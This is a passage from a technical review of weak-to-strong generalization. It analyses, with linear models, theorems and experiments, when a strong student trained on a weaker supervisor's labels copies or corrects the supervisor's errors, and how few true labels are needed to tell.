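| None ($c = 0$) | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| $c = 0.01$ | 0.165 | 0.220 |
| $c = 0.1$ | 0.225 | 0.395 |
| $c = 1$ | 0.400 | 0.400 |

All eight students have zero error on their training labels, so we can't tell from the training misfit which of them repeat the supervisor's mistakes. In the two middle rows, more labels make the student worse.

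*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives an earlier, more extreme result. In yes-or-no classification, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, the level of guessing, while its student's approaches 100%. The supervisor's features are rescaled copies of some of the student's, so the student could represent its supervisor exactly. Wu and Sahai impose this condition to rule out easier explanations, such as supervisor errors that act like independent noise for the student.

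Both models have a small group of high-variance directions, one of which determines the true answer, and a far larger group of low-variance directions. The difference in variance between the two groups is greater in the student's features. The weak labels depend slightly on the true direction, but they also contain errors spread over very many other directions. Given enough labels, the student learns the dependence on the true direction but little of the error in any other single direction.

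Wu and Sahai's theorem expresses the number of weak labels the student needs as a power of $n$, the number of labels that trained the supervisor. For example, suppose the student has $n^2$ features and the supervisor has $n^{1.9}$. For one choice of variances that meets the theorem's conditions, the student's accuracy approaches 50% if it has fewer than about $n^{1.1}$ weak labels and 100% if it has more, up to $n^{1.3}$, where the theorem stops applying. With $n = 10{,}000$, the switch would come at about 25,000 labels. The theorem describes the limit of large $n$, and in their simulations with $n = 50$, accuracy rose gradually. They expect the student to imitate its supervisor once labels far outnumber features.

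The result is consistent with the lower limit on the student's squared error. If the supervisor barely beats guessing, the student's squared error must be close to that of predicting zero, but the student's tiny predictions can still have the right sign.

### Noise rewritten as a feature

In the table above, the student with $c = 0.01$ and 1,000 labels has the same error as the student without a handwriting feature. The first student can express a function that includes handwriting, while handwriting is noise to the second, but 1,000 labels are too few for this difference to affect the error.

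Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, turn this into a general argument. Let labels be $y = \beta^\top x + \xi$, with $\xi$ independent noise. The same labels follow without any noise from a longer list of features and weights:

$$x' = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ \sqrt{t}\,\xi \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta' = \begin{pmatrix} \beta \\ 1/\sqrt{t} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta'^\top x' = \beta^\top x + \xi .$$

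If $t = 0.0001$, the extra feature is $0.01\,\xi$ and its correct weight is 100. A student biased toward small weights hardly uses it, and as $t$ goes to zero, the fit on $x'$ becomes identical to the fit on $x$. With more features than labels, a noisy problem is therefore indistinguishable from a noise-free one with a complicated target. Wei and colleagues show that the same construction covers misspecification, where the unseen part of the target replaces $\xi$.

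The argument holds only if there are more features than labels or there is a penalty on the weights. If labels outnumber features and there is no penalty, least squares finds the weight of 100 exactly, however small $t$ is.

For a student with too many features, the variance of the directions containing the supervisor's error, relative to the number of labels, therefore matters more than whether the error is deterministic. A deterministic error in a direction with tiny variance acts like independent noise, but their effects diverge as labels are added, because $t$ stays fixed while $N$ grows. In the table, the value for the student with $c = 0.01$ rises from 0.165 at 1,000 labels to 0.220 at 100,000, and would eventually reach 0.4. Independent noise is the limiting case $c = 0$, in which the student never copies the noise, however many labels it gets.

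Wei and colleagues tested generalized cross-validation on features from image-recognition networks. This classical formula estimates a linear model's error on new inputs from its training error and the spread of its features, without separating noise from signal. Over 90% of its predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error. For a student trained on weak labels, the formula would estimate the distance to the supervisor on new inputs, not the distance to the target.

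### Stopping before the student has copied everything

Medvedev and colleagues study a supervisor that makes only misspecification errors, because it has few random features. Their student has infinitely many features of the same type and unlimited weak labels, so it has to stop training early to avoid copying the supervisor exactly.

Let $h_1, h_2, \dots$ be the student's feature directions, as orthogonal functions with average square 1, and let $\lambda_k$ be their variances. After training by gradient descent in very small steps for a time $t$, the student is

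$$s_t = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right)\langle g, h_k\rangle\,h_k .$$

After training for time $t$, the student has copied a share $1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}$ of the supervisor's function in each direction $k$. With too few labels, that share was about $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + \tau)$, so limited training time and limited labels both keep directions with large $\lambda_k$ and suppress those with small $\lambda_k$. Early stopping adds no effective noise here because the student has unlimited labels.

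Suppose the target is a single input coordinate with variance 1, and there are 262,144 other coordinates with variance $1/4{,}096$ each. A supervisor with 4,096 random features cannot isolate the first coordinate because each feature mixes all the coordinates. Its error is about 0.015, and more than 98% of that error lies in the other coordinates. At $t = 8.3$, the student has copied 99.98% of the supervisor's weight on the first coordinate and only 0.2% of its weights on the others. The student's error is about 0.00024, close to $0.015^2$, and comes almost entirely from the supervisor's shrinkage of the target.

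The theorem behind this example bounds the student's error by the square of the supervisor's, up to constants, logarithmic factors and the number of coordinates that the target uses. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Medvedev and colleagues prove an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, assuming that the features behave like Gaussian ones and that the input has more than 200 dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a supervisor error of 0.01 corresponds to a student error of about 0.001 with exponent 1.49 and 0.0001 with exponent 2. In their simulations, the fitted exponents were 1.85 for ReLU networks and 2.03 for linear ones.

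The exponent cannot exceed 2 here, because the lower limit of $\tfrac34 L^2$ for a supervisor error $L$ applies to students that stop early. A chain of students, each trained on the labels of the one before, cannot have an exponent above 2 either. Medvedev and colleagues prove that every student in such a chain has an error of at least $(1 - \sqrt{1-L})^2$, which is never below $\tfrac14L^2$. For $L = 0.4$, this limit is 0.051, compared with 0.126 for a single student.

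Oliveira and Paquette close the gap between the exponents 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks. They derive formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. Assuming Gaussian-like features, they find that the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's if the target is a polynomial of a single degree (precisely, a spherical harmonic) and the supervisor is wide enough to learn it. Simulations agree closely with their result.

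Their formulas split the student's error into a bias, which falls during training, and a variance over the random draw of the supervisor's features, which rises. So a misspecification error that is fixed for one supervisor is partly random across supervisors with different features. In the numerical case above, averaging many such supervisors would cancel their errors in the irrelevant coordinates and leave the same shrinkage as early stopping.

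Mixed targets are harder because the student learns parts of different degree at different times. Suppose the inputs have $p$ dimensions and the target has a degree-two part and a much smaller degree-four part. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the supervisor has $p^5$ units and can learn both parts. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's error on the large one. The supervisor's error is of order $p^{-3}$, and the student's is at best of order $p^{-5}$, which is the supervisor's error raised to the power $5/3$. In another example, the supervisor has only $p^3$ units and cannot learn the degree-four part. The student's error is then smaller than the supervisor's by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

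### How much of the target lies in weak directions

Keeping only the strong directions removes part of the target too, unless the target lies entirely within them, as Medvedev and colleagues assume. Estimates by Wei and colleagues for several image networks suggest that it does not. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, the part of the target beyond the $i$-th strongest feature direction falls only as about $i^{-0.18}$. A student that kept ten times as many directions would reduce the part it misses by only about a third. Without pretraining, the reduction would be about 14%.

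These estimates are closer to the power-law model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In the four pretrained cases, the variances fall roughly as $i^{-1.2}$ to $i^{-1.35}$ and the target's weights are of similar size in all directions. That model predicts a gain at such exponents whenever the number of labels is a fixed share of the number of features. It also assumes that the supervisor's error comes from noise and limited data, but Wei and colleagues measured only how the target is distributed across directions and did not measure a weak supervisor's errors.

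## Experiments on neural networks and prediction without true labels

Testing the linear account on real networks requires sets of weak labels with the same number of errors but different kinds of errors. Burns and colleagues made such sets by flipping true labels.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

One of the six label sets contained the weak model's own labels. The other five had labels flipped at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the prompts where the ceiling model (the strong model trained on true labels) was least confident, and on the prompts it got right with the most confidence. The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between the six sets.

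A small linear model shows why it matters which labels are flipped. Let the student's only feature be the ceiling model's score $c$, a standard normal variable, and let the true label be the sign of $c$. With unlimited labels, the student's weight on $c$ is the average product of label and score, which for true labels is the average of $|c|$, about 0.80. Flipping a label changes its product from $+|c|$ to $-|c|$, so flips reduce the weight more where $|c|$ is large.

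| Which 20% of the labels are flipped | Student's weight on the score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Least confident | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.48 |
| Longest or shortest prompts, if length is unrelated to the score | 0.48 |
| Most confident | 0.10 |

The weight is positive in every row, so this student still gives the right answer on every input, but the last row is close to the threshold where this fails. If more than about 24% of the labels were flipped, starting with the most confident, the weight would turn negative and the student would be wrong on every input.

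In this calculation, flipping the labels of the longest prompts does no more harm than flipping labels at random, yet the real students quickly learned those errors. To learn them, the student needs a feature for the product of answer and length, because the weak label is the true answer on short prompts and its opposite on long ones. A separate length feature gets a weight of zero if length is unrelated to the answer. The large networks in the experiment evidently had a product feature or built one during fine-tuning. The linear account can explain the result after the fact, but predicting it would have required knowing which products the student's features contain.

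The linear model does better on the order of events during training. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving, while those trained on labels with the weak model's errors often improved and then declined. A linear model fits strong directions first, so these curves are what one would expect if the target lies in strong directions, the weak model's errors lie in weaker ones, and random flips lie in no particular direction. Burns and colleagues found that the extra training term that rewards confidence reduced the decline.

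The decline also started too early to come from memorizing individual labels. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often peaked and fell well before the student had seen every example once. Errors in labels that the student sees only once can steadily lower accuracy on new inputs only if the student generalizes from them. In the linear model, the student generalizes from the copied part of the error, whereas the effect of the leftover shrinks as labels accumulate. Without true labels, it is difficult to know when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels recovered 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping at the best true accuracy.

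*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports the same overfitting for three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. Its abstract also warns that simply deleting the wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments on language models that the student should not train too long on weak labels.

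### Supervisors that are easy or impossible to imitate

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used linear classifiers as both supervisors and students, so the student's features were known. The features came from a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family, computed on a set of science questions. Each supervisor used only the first $k$ features and learned from 10,000 true labels. It then labeled 13,000 further questions for students that had at least as many features, so every student could reproduce its supervisor exactly.

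The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors agreed with the true labels, though not always, probably because the data were finite and the classifiers had a light penalty on their weights. When random flips replaced the supervisors' errors at the same error rate, students became much more accurate than their labels. A third version combined both kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's.

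A full neural network behaves similarly when its input includes the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak model's answer, which gives the student a feature equal to the supervisor's function. Students then recovered on average 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term they recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80%. The students were as capable as before, but the supervisor was easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect this to matter for future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

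In the main experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest linear model. In that model, a larger student has all the features of a smaller one and more. With unlimited labels, it copies at least as much of the supervisor's error, because projecting onto a larger span can't make the copied part smaller. Either larger models don't simply add features to those of smaller ones, or limited training kept them from fitting the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit each other's errors when fine-tuning data are limited. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

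Students that are linear by design can improve on their supervisors. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the older network AlexNet labeled images to train linear classifiers on the frozen features of two newer networks. The newer networks had learned from images without labels, so they had never been given the categories.

| Student's features | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with true labels | Gap recovered |
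|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

### A measure computed from the two models' features

Predicting how much of the supervisor's error a student will copy seems to require the true labels. Xue and colleagues try to do without them. They start from their theorem that the prediction gap is approximately $\frac1N|P_s(I-P_w)\mathbf{y}|^2$, where $P_s(I-P_w)$ picks out what the student can learn and the supervisor cannot. The operator norm of a matrix, written $\|\cdot\|_{\text{op}}$, is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector, so

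$$\frac1N\big|P_s(I-P_w)\mathbf{y}\big|^2 \;\le\; \|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\text{op}}^2\cdot\frac{|\mathbf{y}|^2}{N} .$$

The last factor, the mean squared label, is the same for every supervisor on a given task, so comparing supervisors requires only the norm. The norm depends on the two models' features and the student's inputs. Using it amounts to replacing the actual labels with the ones for which this pair of models would do worst.

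Both matrices have one row and one column per input, so one can multiply them without knowing which features of the two models correspond. Measuring the overlaps on the UTKFace photographs required knowing this.

Suppose the student's features have strength 1 in some direction, the supervisor's have strength $\mu$, and both models have a penalty of 0.1. The student learns a share $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$ of whatever lies in this direction, and the supervisor misses a share $0.1/(\mu + 0.1)$ of it. The product of these two shares is 0.15 for $\mu = 0.5$ and 0.61 for $\mu = 0.05$. If the two models have the same directions, the norm is the largest such product.

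Without penalties, the norm would be exactly 1 whenever the student has more feature directions than the supervisor, because at least one direction in the student's span is then orthogonal to everything the supervisor can express. The norm could not distinguish between such supervisors, so the measure depends heavily on the penalties. In a real network, the penalties also have to represent early stopping and other side effects of training, so Xue and colleagues treat them as adjustable settings, along with a cutoff for which directions are strong enough to count.

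They tested the measure in three set-ups, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a transformer for molecules | 150 small transformers | Physical properties of molecules (3 datasets) | A linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Text classification (2 datasets) | A linear layer |
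| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | The whole network |

The 150 transformers came in three sizes and had 1 to 50 rounds of pretraining. Qwen-7B's features change during fine-tuning, so Xue and colleagues used its internal activations from before fine-tuning as a rough substitute.

In all three set-ups, the norm had a strong rank correlation with the student's error, so ordering the supervisors by either one gave nearly the same ranking. The norm also reflected differences between supervisors that their size did not. Some of the smallest molecule transformers produced better students than some twice their width, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the smaller language models, the norm still tracked the student's error, while the number of activations predicted it poorly.

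The claim that no labels are needed doesn't fully hold for the reported Qwen-7B results. Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings (two cutoffs and seven values for each of two penalties) and reported the best one for each dataset. Finding the best one requires the students' measured errors, and so true labels. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, so this selection did not create the correlation. Part of the correlation may still reflect the general quality of the supervisors, because a model with better features covers more directions and also makes fewer mistakes.

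### Similarity between supervisor and student

A different predictor compares the two models' answers instead of their features. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them. If two models with these accuracies agree on 84%, then $\kappa = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. Computing $\kappa$ requires some true labels because $c_{\text{exp}}$ depends on the models'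 accuracies.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and ran each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments, using the confidence term. The more similar a student was to its supervisor before training, the less it improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

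They count improvement from the student's own accuracy before training, not from the supervisor's. On average, accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything only the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

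The last row comes from sorting the test questions by which models got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on true labels was right, the student answered 71.9% correctly and, since these are yes-or-no questions, gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. Where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned some correct answers that training on true labels had not produced. A linear student cannot learn anything outside the span of its features, so either fine-tuning changed the features or the model trained on true labels had not yet learned all that its features allowed.

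Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models within groups of similar accuracy and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even between models from different developers. If dissimilar errors help, this trend is unfavorable. Their evidence that dissimilarity improves training is correlational, as they stress. Showing that it causes the improvement would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

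### The same unlabeled data with opposite outcomes

Li and Cai prove that no method restricted to inputs, features and weak labels can always tell whether a student will outperform its supervisor. Expanding the two squared errors of a supervisor $g$ and its student $s$ gives

$$\text{gain} = \|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2 - 2\,\langle f,\, g - s\rangle .$$

The first two terms are average squares of known predictions, so they can be estimated to any precision with enough unlabeled data. The last term depends on the target, through the target's average product with the part of the supervisor's function that the student did not learn.

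In their example, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The supervisor is $g = 2u + z + v$. The student's features are $u$ and $z$, so it learns $s = 2u + z$. The target is either $\tfrac12u + v$ or $-\tfrac12u - v$. Everything observable without true labels is the same in both cases.

| | Target $\tfrac12u + v$ | Target $-\tfrac12u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
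| Supervisor's error function | $1.5u + z$ | $2.5u + z + 2v$ |
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | **−1** | **3** |

The observable part of the gain is $6 - 5 = 1$. Dropping $v$ lowers the student's gain by 2 if the target contains $v$ and raises it by 2 if the target contains $-v$. Any rule for deciding whether the student beats the supervisor must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets.

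Li and Cai add a second supervisor, $-2u + z - v$, with the gains reversed. The best mixture gives the supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8, but which one gets the larger weight depends on the target. Equal weights give 0.25 extra error in either case, and no rule can guarantee less without true labels.

Both supervisors are poor, since predicting zero for every input would have an error of only 1.25. The same ambiguity also arises with accurate supervisors. Suppose a supervisor prices houses at $2u + 0.5v$ and a student has only the size feature, so it learns $2u$. If the true price is $2u + v$, the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student's is 1. If location makes no difference and the true price is $2u$, the supervisor's error is still 0.25 and the student's is zero. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, but the gain is −0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

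If the student can express the target, the unknown term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. But we cannot determine from unlabeled data whether the student can express the target, because that depends on the target.

### What a few true labels add

The only missing quantity needed to find one supervisor's gain is $\langle f, g - s\rangle$, which one can estimate by averaging $y\,(g - s)$ over a sample of inputs with true labels $y$. The student's number of features does not directly affect how many labels this takes.

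In the example with two targets, $g - s = v$. If the true labels contain noise of variance 1, each product $yv$ has variance 1.25, so the gain estimated from 20 labels has a standard error of $2\sqrt{1.25/20} = 0.5$. The possible gains of −1 and 3 are two and six standard errors from zero, so the estimate usually has the right sign.

Comparing the errors of supervisor and student on the 20 labeled inputs is simpler but less precise, because it also estimates $\|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2$ from those inputs, although unlabeled data already provide it. For the first target, this raises the variance contributed by each label from 5 to 17, so the same precision requires more than three times as many labels.

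Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels. Checking many supervisors at once can also take more labels, depending on how much the supervisors differ. In simulations by Li and Cai, getting the sign of every gain right with 90% probability took 100 to 110 labels for identical supervisors, whether there were 2 or 256 of them. For supervisors with unrelated functions, it took 175 labels with 2 supervisors and 749 with 256.

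Choosing how to weight several supervisors is a separate problem, because the mixture with the largest gain need not produce the best student. With $m$ supervisors, at most $m - 1$ numbers about the target are missing, and knowing how the supervisors were trained can reduce that number. In simulations with 2, 4 and 8 missing directions, choosing the weights from $n$ true labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$ added an average error of 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times $\sigma^2/n$. Fitting the whole student to the same labels would add about $\sigma^2/n$ per feature.

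A random sample of true labels may not show which of two supervisors is better if they differ only on rare inputs. If those inputs make up 1% of cases, a sample of 100 labeled inputs contains none of them with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$.

### Ranking supervisors and judging a single one

The correlations that Xue and colleagues found do not contradict this impossibility result. Their norm, like any quantity computed without true labels, takes the same value for both targets in each example. In the house example it is zero if the penalties are negligible, because the supervisor has both features and the student's only feature is one of them. Zero is correct for the difference between training the student on weak labels and on true labels, since it learns $2u$ either way. But the norm does not measure whether $2u$ is better than the supervisor's own predictions.

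The norm is a worst-case measure over possible labels, but it can rank supervisors well on the actual labels if the tasks people care about tend to depend on the directions that good pretrained features represent strongly. The correlations on real tasks rest on this regularity, which held for the eight datasets Xue and colleagues tried. It could fail for a task that depends on something unusual, and the unlabeled data would not show the failure.

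Even a predictor that correlates strongly with the student's error puts many pairs of supervisors in the wrong order. The lowest rank correlation that Xue and colleagues report for Qwen-7B is 0.6. If the predictor and the student's error follow a joint normal distribution, a predictor with that correlation orders a randomly chosen pair of supervisors correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

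The supervisor's own accuracy is no more reliable a guide. In the synthetic experiments of Li and Cai, its rank correlation is 0.70 when errors are evenly spread and 0.34 when they are structured. By the same conversion, choosing by accuracy would identify the better of two supervisors about 75% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second.

A label-free measure is therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of candidate supervisors, so that the scarce true labels can be used on the few that remain. If the same labels are used to choose a supervisor and to estimate its gain, the estimate tends to be too favorable. One can set some labels aside for the final check, or use Li and Cai's wider error margins, which hold for all mixtures of the supervisors at once.
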